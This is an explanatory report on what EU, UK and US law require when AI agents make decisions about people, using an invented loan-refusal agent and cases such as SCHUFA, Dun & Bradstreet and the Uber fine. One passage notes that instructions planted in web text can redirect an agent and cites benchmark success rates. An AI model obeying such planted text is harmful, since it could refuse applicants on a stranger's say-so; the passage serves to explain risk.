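# Explaining decisions made by AI agents: what the law requires and whether it can be met

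## What the law asks to have explained, and how an AI agent reaches a decision

An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell a person how or why a decision about them was reached. These duties come mainly from data protection law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); credit law, which requires US lenders to give reasons when they reject an applicant; and administrative law, which governs public bodies. Much of this law developed around decisions made by people and, later, by statistical programs that turn a fixed set of facts into a score.

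AI agents fit neither picture well. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as database queries or web searches and acting on the results. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), a legal overview of the EU and UK rules, mentions hiring and the triage of medical appointments among the proposed uses for agents. An organisation that lets an agent refuse someone a job or a loan may owe that person an explanation. It then has to work out what happened over the whole run, from the arrival of the case to the outcome.

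### Why the duties exist

In 2017 the English Court of Appeal held that a council should have given reasons for approving a football stadium on protected Green Belt land. The council's committee had gone against its planning officer's advice without explaining why. The legal blog Public Law for Everyone, in *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), quotes at length from Lord Justice Elias's explanation of why reasons matter in general. He said that having to write reasons focuses the decision-maker's mind, which makes a lawful decision more likely, and that reasons help the people affected judge whether the decision was lawful and whether to appeal. He added that giving reasons supports public confidence and respects a person's interest in understanding what has happened to them. He also acknowledged, more briefly, that reasons able to withstand lawyers' scrutiny are a burden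 to write and that national security may occasionally justify giving none.

Later that year, in a UK Supreme Court ruling on development near Dover, Lord Carnwath treated effective supervision by the courts as the general rationale for giving reasons. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on the ruling raises the difficulty that this rationale alone would require reasons for nearly every official decision, since nearly all are open to judicial review.

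In US credit law, the duty to explain arose from concern about discrimination. Since 1976, Congress has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to the Senate report behind the rule, which Judge Politz quoted in *Terry S. Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), having to explain refusals discourages lenders from discriminating. It also shows applicants where their credit falls short and gives them a chance to correct wrong or incomplete information the lender relied on.

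In that case, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 of credit to buy a BMW. The lender, GMAC, refused with a form letter that said "credit references are insufficient". Its credit supervisor had in fact found Fischl's credit history too short, with no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. The credit report the supervisor had also contained mistakes. It listed one of Fischl's two current jobs as a past one and a store account in good standing as a mere inquiry. The letter did not mention the report. The appeals court found the stated reason misleading, or at best too vague, because Fischl could not use it to improve the application, correct the record or guard against discrimination.

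Under European data protection law, an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its ruling this way in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month.

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs different information from someone who wants a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the person assumes. Someone who accepts a refusal as correct wants to know what to change about themselves, which the technical literature calls recourse. Someone who thinks the refusal is a mistake wants evidence that could overturn it. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence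 that should overturn a decision by the decider's own standards: wrong facts about the person, overlooked facts that would have reversed the outcome, and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that the burden of finding the error falls on the person contesting the decision. That person usually knows their own circumstances well but knows very little about the decider's process.

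Disciplining the decision-maker is the purpose most easily lost when software decides. Elias's argument works because an official who expects to give reasons thinks harder beforehand. A lender gets little of that benefit if one program makes the decision and another writes the reason afterwards, however well the reason reads.

### Three things called an explanation

"Explanation" can mean an account of how a system works in general, the cause of one outcome, or the justification for that outcome. Fischl's refusal shows how much these can differ.

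GMAC used what the judgment calls a judgmental system, in which an employee looks at income, employment, home ownership and credit references and forms a professional view. This general account was true of every applicant, so Fischl would have learned nothing from it about the refusal. The UK data protection regulator's guidance, as Evans and colleagues describe it, similarly distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the procedure is sound, from outcome-based ones, which clarify a specific result. The GDPR's preamble also distinguishes information that people should get before a decision from an explanation of the decision afterwards, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) found in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

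The size of the loan and the short history caused Fischl's refusal. A refusal can have a cause that does not justify it, such as a misread figure, prejudice or a typing error.

A justification consists of reasons that make the outcome acceptable: true facts, a rule that applies to them, and an argument connecting the two. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that this is what lawyers actually want, and that much technical work on explaining models misses it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, likewise distinguishes how a decision arose from why it should stand. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) calls for both the justification and the causal chain after a decision, and lists them as separate items.

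The meaning of "justification" is not settled. Huang and Grote use the word broadly, for whether it is defensible to use a given model at all, considering everyone whose case it will be used to decide. They acknowledge an opposing view that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. That narrower sense is the useful one for a statement of reasons, the text that sets out the grounds of a decision for the person concerned.

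A lender may have a good reason for refusing credit that played no part in the refusal, or may accurately describe what caused the refusal without justifying it. US credit law, at least, does not seem to accept a justification in place of the cause. The Federal Reserve Board's interpretation, which Politz quoted, required reasons to relate to factors "actually scored or considered" by the lender, which rules out a good reason that the lender did not use.

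### What happens in an agent's run

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system by its working cycle. The system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, calls tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan. It repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, and people check in far less often than it acts.

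The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. When it writes a request for a tool in the right format, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before writing more. The agent's memory may be just this growing context, or a separate store that the software can search in the same run or a later one. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's text becomes the second agent's instruction. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe a typical division of labour, in which a planning agent splits up the task and keeps interim results in shared memory while an executing agent fetches outside data.

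An invented example makes this concrete. A lender's agent refuses a loan after 12 steps:

| Step | Kind of step | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Instruction | The agent reads the application and the lender's instruction to approve or refuse it |
| 2 | Plan | It writes a list of things to check |
| 3 | Tool call | It fetches the applicant's credit score |
| 4 | Tool call | It fetches six months of bank statements |
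| 5 | Tool call | It searches the web for the applicant's employer |
| 6 | Retrieved document | It opens an article about layoffs at that employer |
| 7 | Memory | It saves notes on what it has found so far |
| 8 | Handover | It passes the bank statements to a second agent and asks for monthly disposable income |
| 9 | Second agent's work | The second agent sorts the transactions and counts a monthly €100 transfer to savings as spending |
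| 10 | Result | The second agent reports disposable income of €310 a month |
| 11 | Written reasoning | The first agent compares €310 with the lender's guideline of €350 and concludes that it should refuse |
| 12 | Outcome | It records the refusal and sends the applicant a message |

The written reasoning and the message both give low disposable income as the only ground. Without the mistake in step 9, disposable income would have been €410, which is €60 above the guideline. The article may have changed the outcome or made no difference. Its absence from the written reasoning does not show that it had no effect, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what caused its behaviour.

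All three senses of explanation apply here. "We use AI to assess income and credit data" is a true general account, but it does not help the applicant challenge the decision. "Your disposable income is below our guideline" has the form of a justification but rests on a false fact. The cause includes the miscounted transfer and perhaps the article. The difference also matters for recourse. Advice to free up another €40 a month would lead the applicant to cut spending that was never too high, while the €310 figure and a note of how the agent reached it would let them find the mistake in a few minutes.

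### Where a scoring model is simpler

A conventional scoring model works from a list of inputs, or features, that its designers fixed in advance: income, age, existing debts and so on. Freiesleben and colleagues write the decision as a simple rule. Let *x* be the recorded features of an applicant, *p̂*(*x*) the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, and *τ* a threshold that the lender has chosen. Then

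approve if *p̂*(*x*) > *τ*; otherwise refuse.

An error can therefore arise in only a few ways. The recorded features may be wrong. The estimate *p̂* may differ from the true probability for people with those features. Or the features may leave out something decisive about this person, so that even a perfect estimate for people with those features is too low for someone who would have repaid.

For an agent there is no such list. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, represent a run as a sequence

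(*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T),

where *s* is the agent's state at each step (its memory and plan), *a* the action it takes and *o* what it observes as a result. Success or failure belongs to the sequence as a whole. To explain it, one has to ask why the agent took this action at this point, given what it had seen and what else it could have done.

As a result, the agent partly chooses its own inputs. A lender with a scoring model can read the feature list before anyone applies and remove anything unlawful or irrelevant. In the loan example, the search in step 5 brought in news about employers, though nobody had decided that it should count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes that explanations for agents should cover actions as well as predictions, and should identify the instruction, retrieved source and permission behind each. GMAC's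 credit supervisor also had some freedom over what to weigh, so in that way an agent is closer to judgmental lending than to a scorecard. But Fischl could telephone the supervisor and ask, and a GMAC employee had to answer questions at trial. With an agent, the best evidence is the execution log (the stored record of the run), if someone kept it.

Much of the agent's input is also prose. A feature such as "years in current job" has a single value, right or wrong, but to use an article about layoffs the agent must work out whether it concerns the right company, how old it is, and whether the applicant's department is affected. Outside text carries a further risk because it enters the same context as the lender's instructions, and Syed and colleagues note that language models do not reliably keep the two apart. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which planted instructions succeeded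 against an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is a poor guide to current agents, but such attacks are still possible, and a sentence that a stranger put on a web page could cause a refusal.

An error in an early step can carry through to later ones. In step 11 of the example, the arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number, so a reviewer who looked only at that step would find nothing to correct. Chaduvula and colleagues offer some evidence that such errors matter. They took the logs of an agent working through 50 airline customer-service tasks and had a second model, which did not know the outcomes, mark where the agent had lost track of the facts. It found such lapses in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages rest on small numbers. They fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere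 counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern did not appear on a second benchmark of web tasks, but the agent succeeded there in only 2 of 33 attempts, too few to conclude much. The study also used models from 2025. The results suggest that losing track of the facts often goes along with failure in long tasks, but they do not show how often it causes the failure.

Finally, the same case can come out differently on a second run. A fixed scoring model always returns the same score for the same features. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs on one application may follow different plans, and the web search may return different pages on a different day. On another run, the loan agent might never open the article, or might give the second agent the statements with an instruction that leads it to treat savings correctly. If half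 of such runs end in approval, "we refused because your disposable income was too low" may still describe the run that produced the refusal, but it leaves out the role of chance, which the applicant would surely want to know about. This resembles the conflicting predictions that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as a ground for reversal, except that here the conflict arises within a single system.

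## Which step counts as the decision, and who has to explain it

The invented loan refusal involved 12 steps, two agents and several outside sources. Before the lender can explain the decision, it has to know which step the law treats as the decision. The obvious choice is step 12, where the agent records the refusal. But the credit score in step 3 or the second agent's income figure in step 10 may already have determined the outcome. If so, the duty to explain may apply to that earlier step, and part of it may fall on another company.

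### The three conditions of Article 22

In EU law, which step counts as the decision and who has to explain it depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) said that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

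The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right described in the text. There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller (the body that decides why and how personal data are processed) that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or union membership. These limits could easily apply to a loan agent, because six months of bank statements may show payments to a clinic, a church or a union.

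The GDPR's specific explanation duties depend on the same conditions. Where they hold, the controller must tell people that it takes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it obtains their data and when they ask. The UK regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance page *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* that organisations outside Article 22 still need a lawful basis and must follow the general data protection principles, even when a person takes part in the decision. But those general obligations give a refused applicant much weaker grounds for demanding an explanation.

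The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability. Whether a decision is significant is easier to judge at the extremes. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. At the other extreme, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026 as guidance by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes an agent that searches for events online and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests. The agent makes many choices about people, but none is an Article 22 decision.

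### A score that was itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

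If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ a useful explanation. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but said it had decided nothing. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection. It held that producing the score was itself a decision rather than a preparatory act, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

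The ruling's reach depends a good deal on that finding. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do to settle the point. The ruling may therefore not cover a bank that often lends to people with poor scores. The Court also alternated between describing a score on which the lender draws strongly and one that plays "a determining role". These differ slightly, because a factor can weigh heavily without settling the outcome. The difference did not matter in OQ's case, but it might for an agent that weighs ten factors.

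### Applying the test inside an agent's run

SCHUFA suggests examining any step in a run by asking how often people who get a bad result at that step also get a bad final outcome, and whether anything that happens in between could realistically change that outcome.

An insurer might use an agent to screen claims and flag some as suspicious. The flag is probably a decision in its own right if it stops payment at once. It probably isn't if the claim goes to an investigator who clears half of the claimants, although the delay could still hurt someone who needs the money to repair a roof.

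The decision is harder to identify when an agent ranks people. Suppose an agent ranks 400 job applicants and passes the top 20 to a recruiter, who reads those applications carefully. Nobody reads the other 380, so the ranking has ended those applicants' chances. The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026) reports a warning to a company that planned to use AI to score CVs and, where appropriate, to prioritise candidates. The authority said that the tool could directly influence who gets a job or a promotion, and that applicants must receive clear information about its role.

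Organisations may prefer to call such a step sorting rather than deciding. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* describes a dispute over software that the UK Home Office used on visa applications. The defence was that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, that defence would be weak if applicants allocated to the unfavourable group were nearly always refused.

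The second agent's €310 figure in the loan example resembles a SCHUFA score on a small scale, because the refusal rested on it. But the whole process belonged to one lender and no person took part, so Article 22 covers the refusal whichever step counts as the decision, and the lender has to explain all of it. Whether an earlier step counts as the decision matters more when a person enters late in the process or when another company produced the crucial figure.

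A further difficulty, which the Court did not have to consider, is that an agent's steps can vary between runs. SCHUFA gave a bank the same kind of number for every applicant, so one could count how often a low score led to refusal. An agent may calculate disposable income in one run and skip it in the next, which leaves no consistent step to count. A lender can avoid this by requiring the agent to take certain steps in every run. If it does not, it may make more sense to treat the whole run as the decision.

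Two years before the judgment, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had analysed processes that mix manual and automated stages. They found five complications:

- **Selective automation.** A process can involve people in general and still leave some individuals with no human input, like the 380 applicants.
- **Location.** The law does not make clear which stage is "the decision".
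- **Potential or actual effects.** If an automated check could lead to refusal but this applicant passes it, it is unclear whether the check was significant for that applicant.
- **Foreclosed outcomes.** An early automated stage can remove options before a person gets to choose.
- **Attention to the last step.** Asking only about the final decision draws attention away from the stages that shaped it.

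In her review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt treats the last point as perhaps the most important. Her example is an employee who sets an insurance price using software that estimates how much the customer is willing to pay. Article 22 seems not to apply because the employee makes the final decision, even if the estimate largely determined the price.

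Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic systems. The SCHUFA judgment has since dealt with one pattern, in which a single number leads almost automatically to a result. Their doubt still seems justified for a long agent run in which a dozen steps each shift the outcome a little.

### When a person's involvement counts

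Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation cannot escape it by fabricating human involvement, according to joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 would similarly require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

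Suppose the lender now requires a loan officer to approve every refusal. The agent sends the officer a one-page file showing disposable income of €310, a guideline of €350 and a recommendation to refuse. The officer has ten years' experience and full authority to overrule the agent, but will still approve the refusal because nothing on the page looks wrong. The €100 transfer to savings appears only in the bank statements, which the officer has not seen.

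The officer's review is probably a formality. It differs from a manager's decision based on a summary, which nobody calls automated, because the manager's summary came from a person who had exercised judgment about the case and could answer questions about it. Here no person has looked at the evidence at any stage. Still, "all the relevant data" can't reasonably mean that the officer must repeat all 12 steps, since the agent would then save no work. A workable middle course is for the officer to check the sources behind any figure that settles the case, which would take a few minutes for the €310.

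It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether officers are really reviewing the agent's decisions. An officer who approves 2,000 refusals in a row may be rubber-stamping them, or the agent may be very accurate. The lender would learn more by adding some files with known errors and counting how many the officers catch.

The AEPD distinguishes four arrangements:

1. The agent proposes and a person acts.
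2. The two collaborate.
3. The agent acts after consulting a person or getting approval.
4. The agent acts while a person observes.

It treats the choice between them as the controller's responsibility. Only the last is solely automated on its face, but the loan officer example shows how the third can be solely automated in practice. The AEPD expects agents to make this worse because their speed and complexity strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Results that look consistent also create an "illusion of reliability".

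People also build an agent, configure it and set its goals before it handles any case. That involvement cannot be enough to make the agent's decisions human ones, because then no decision would ever be solely automated. Human review after a complaint does not change how the original decision was made, although the person affected may have a right to that review.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), applied Article 22 to decisions in which it found no person had taken part at all, and fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB), describes how Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. When low ratings persisted, the deactivation became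 permanent. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The AP found that Uber had breached the ban in Article 22 and had told drivers less about its automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

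Uber disputes some of the facts as well as the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it never permanently deactivated drivers by automated means. It also argued that the problem was small, since it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

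The treatment of temporary suspensions matters most for agents. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, these suspensions counted as automated decisions in their own right because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They were significant because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. On this view, an agent that freezes an account has made a decision at that moment, even if the account holder can dispute it or an employee unfreezes the account the next morning.

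Uber's point about short suspensions is still serious, because the GDPR does not specify how long a loss of income must last to be significant, and losing an hour's income is different from losing a month's. The appeal could narrow the AP's view, and large fines are often challenged or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

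### Changes to the rule in the UK and the EU

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Under Article 22B, significant automated decisions that use sensitive data generally still need explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. The article also bars significant automated decisions where the controller relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

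For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

A British lender can therefore let an agent refuse loans using ordinary financial data without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but it must still give the applicant information about the refusal. Which step counts as the decision now matters more for what the lender has to explain than for whether it may automate. Wording such as "in the taking of the decision" also makes it hard to count a later appeal to a human as human involvement.

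The European Commission proposed a narrower change for the EU in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. That alone would change little, because the CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

The more important change is to the contract exception. A lender that relies on it currently has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could make the same decision. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could make the decision would no longer prevent the lender from automating it.

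The main objection to the proposal is that it would leave "necessary" with very little meaning. A lender that could employ loan officers but finds an agent cheaper would nearly always qualify. In the proposal's favour, the current test gives lenders a reason to add nominal approvers like the officer above, who protect nobody and may hide that the decision was automated. PPC Land suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under the new text. That seems right for the ban, since Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions. The new text seems less likely to have excused Uber's failure to inform drivers.

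EU governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The current wording of Article 22, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA, applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the same text.

### Who owes the explanation

A lender's agent may run on a supplier's software, use a language model hosted by a third company and fetch a score from a credit agency. When an applicant asks for reasons, each of these four companies holds part of the evidence. The lender knows its guideline and the outcome. The supplier may have written the agent's instructions and may store records of its runs. The model provider may have the prompts and responses in its logs. Only the credit agency knows how it calculated the score.

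The GDPR places the duty on the controller, which here is the lender. To work out everyone else's role, the AEPD recommends imagining people in place of the software. If a company hires a travel agency to book staff trips, the agency handles personal data on the company's behalf, which makes it a processor in GDPR terms. A firm that supplies a trip-booking agent as a service has the same role. The AEPD's guidance leads to these results for the services that an agent uses:

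- A service that returns only impersonal information, such as an exchange rate, and cannot link the request to a person has no data protection role.
- A service that receives personal data in order to carry out part of the task, such as a hosted language model, is a processor.
- An organisation that supplies personal data from its own records, such as a public register, is usually a controller itself.

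A processor has to help the controller answer the applicant, but it does not normally have to explain the decision to the applicant itself. The lender therefore cannot answer an applicant just by saying that its supplier's software made the decision. The AEPD expects controllers to document where data go and what role each company plays. A lender would be wise to write access to the supplier's evidence into the contract, because it will have little bargaining power once an applicant has complained. The EU's AI Act places a separate duty to explain on deployers, the bodies that use an AI system under their own authority. In this example, the deployer is also the lender.

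The SCHUFA ruling adds a second duty where an outside score largely determines the result. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the Article 22 obligation then falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The applicant can ask the agency how it arrived at the score and ask the lender how it used the score. This arrangement makes sense because the evidence is divided between the two companies, and neither could answer both questions.

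It is less clear whether the same reasoning could apply to a model provider. The provider's model produced the answer "refuse", and the lender acted on it every time. But SCHUFA chose its own data and method and sold the scores to many lenders, while a model provider typically processes whatever data the lender sends, on the lender's instructions, and so looks more like a processor. A software supplier that sells a ready-made affordability rating, based on its own criteria and its own data on applicants, is much closer to SCHUFA. The AEPD also warns that providers may use customers' data for their own purposes, such as retraining models. A provider that did so would be responsible for that use, but not, on that basis, for explaining the refusal.

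The table applies SCHUFA and the authorities' guidelines to five cases under current EU law. A court could disagree with any of these answers.

| Case | Is there a solely automated decision? | Who owes the explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A loan officer approves the agent's refusal after reading only its one-page file | Probably yes, because the officer could not have found an error in the underlying data | The lender |
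| An agent ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 | Probably yes for the 380 whom nobody considered; probably no for the 20, if the recruiter really chooses between them | The employer |
| An agent suspends a driver's account over suspected fraud and an employee restores it the next day | Yes on the Dutch authority's approach, if losing a day's income is significant; Uber's appeal may affect this | The platform |
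| A lender's agent refuses nearly everyone whose score from an outside agency is too low | Yes, both when the agency produces the score and when the agent refuses the loan | The agency for the score, the lender for the refusal |
| A second agent miscounts a savings transfer, but a loan officer recalculates income from the statements and refuses for another reason | Probably no, because the officer examined the evidence and reached an independent conclusion | Nobody under Article 22, though the lender may owe reasons under credit law |

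## What data protection and AI law require an explanation to contain

The GDPR gives a lender little guidance on what to write when it has to explain why an agent refused credit. It mainly requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and until 2025 it was unclear whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case. The EU's AI Act has added a second right to an explanation, with different wording and a confusing timetable.

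### The wording of the GDPR

The phrase appears in three articles. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. For the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, all three also require the organisation to describe "the significance and the envisaged consequences" for the person.

Article 14 matters more for an agent than for a scoring model. If a loan agent searches the web and finds the applicant's professional profile, the lender has collected personal data that the applicant never supplied. The lender normally has to tell the applicant within a month that it has this data and where the data came from.

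None of the three articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" alongside rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. Article 22(3), the binding provision on these safeguards, omits the explanation. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

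### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi emphasised that omission in a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 can require only a general account of how the system works, because those articles apply before any decision exists. They read Article 15 the same way because it repeats the same wording and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. The drafting history also supported their reading, since the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in the recital. They concluded that people had a more limited right to be informed.

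Selbst and Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at a minimum to exercise the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that a general account of a model can be separated from an explanation of one case. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who understands the model and knows the inputs can work out why it produced a particular result.

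This second argument fails for most agents. An agent's plan and sources can change from run to run, so an applicant could know everything about the model and its instructions and still not know what happened in their own case. The argument from purpose does not have this problem, and it is the one the EU's highest court later accepted.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand.

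An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, and CK went to court again. The court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

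The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required so much. The CJEU first compared language versions of Article 15. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The CJEU then considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot effectively respond to a decision or contest it without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result.

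The CJEU's reading of Article 15 largely settled the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and colleagues were right that recital 71 could not create a right to explanation on its own, but the court used it to support that reading. Because the right comes from Article 15, the person must request an explanation. A lender that refuses an application without giving reasons does not breach Article 15 unless the applicant asks for an explanation and the lender fails to provide one, normally within a month.

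The lender then has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" make this demanding for an agent, because the lender's credit policy describes only what the agent should do. In the loan example, the second agent counted a savings transfer as spending, which was presumably not the policy, so a lender that explained only its policy would describe a procedure it had not followed. The CJEU also said that the "logic" can cover the use of "personal data and other data", so the article about layoffs seems to belong in the explanation if it affected the result, even if it never mentioned the applicant.

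The CJEU held that a controller can't comply by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining. A company that uses an agent therefore can't respond by sending the whole log or by saying that it can't be summarised.

For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested, but did not require, that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation suits a fixed formula better than an agent. If the lender told the loan applicant that another €40 a month would have been enough, the applicant would still not learn about the miscounted transfer. The extra €40 might also not be enough on every run, and the lender could find that out only by testing.

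#### Can the person check the explanation?

In a non-binding opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had advised the CJEU to require more. He said the explanation should cover the criteria and their weighting, and should let the person check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

The judgment does not expressly adopt either point. The CJEU treated the right to check one's personal data as a separate part of Article 15. But it said that if the assessment behind the refusal actually differed from the favourable one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. An explanation therefore has to be true, although the recipient may be unable to verify it.

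This seems to be the judgment's main weakness for agents. An expert who obtained a fixed formula and the data could recalculate the score. With an agent, the lender and its suppliers usually hold the only log, and only they can repeat the run under the same conditions. An applicant who suspects that the layoffs article affected the decision would have to persuade a regulator or court to investigate.

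The separate right to see one's data may therefore help an applicant more than the explanation does. According to the CJEU, personal data include data the controller generated, so the €310 income figure should count, and the applicant can ask for it and compare it with their own accounts. Richard de la Tour cited earlier rulings that a controller may have to provide extracts or even whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data.

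It is less clear whether this right extends to the agent's written reasoning. In Nowak (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. But in YS (2014), under the GDPR's predecessor, it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. An agent's statement that an applicant would probably lose their job would resemble the examiner's comments, while a passage about how to interpret the lender's guideline would be closer to the legal analysis.

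#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

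When an agent makes the decision, the lender may not have all of the disputed information. The supplier may refuse to reveal its prompts to the lender, and the model provider may keep details of the model secret from both. The judgment does not cover cases where a controller cannot submit information because another company holds it. The lender would be in a weak position, because it still has the duty to explain.

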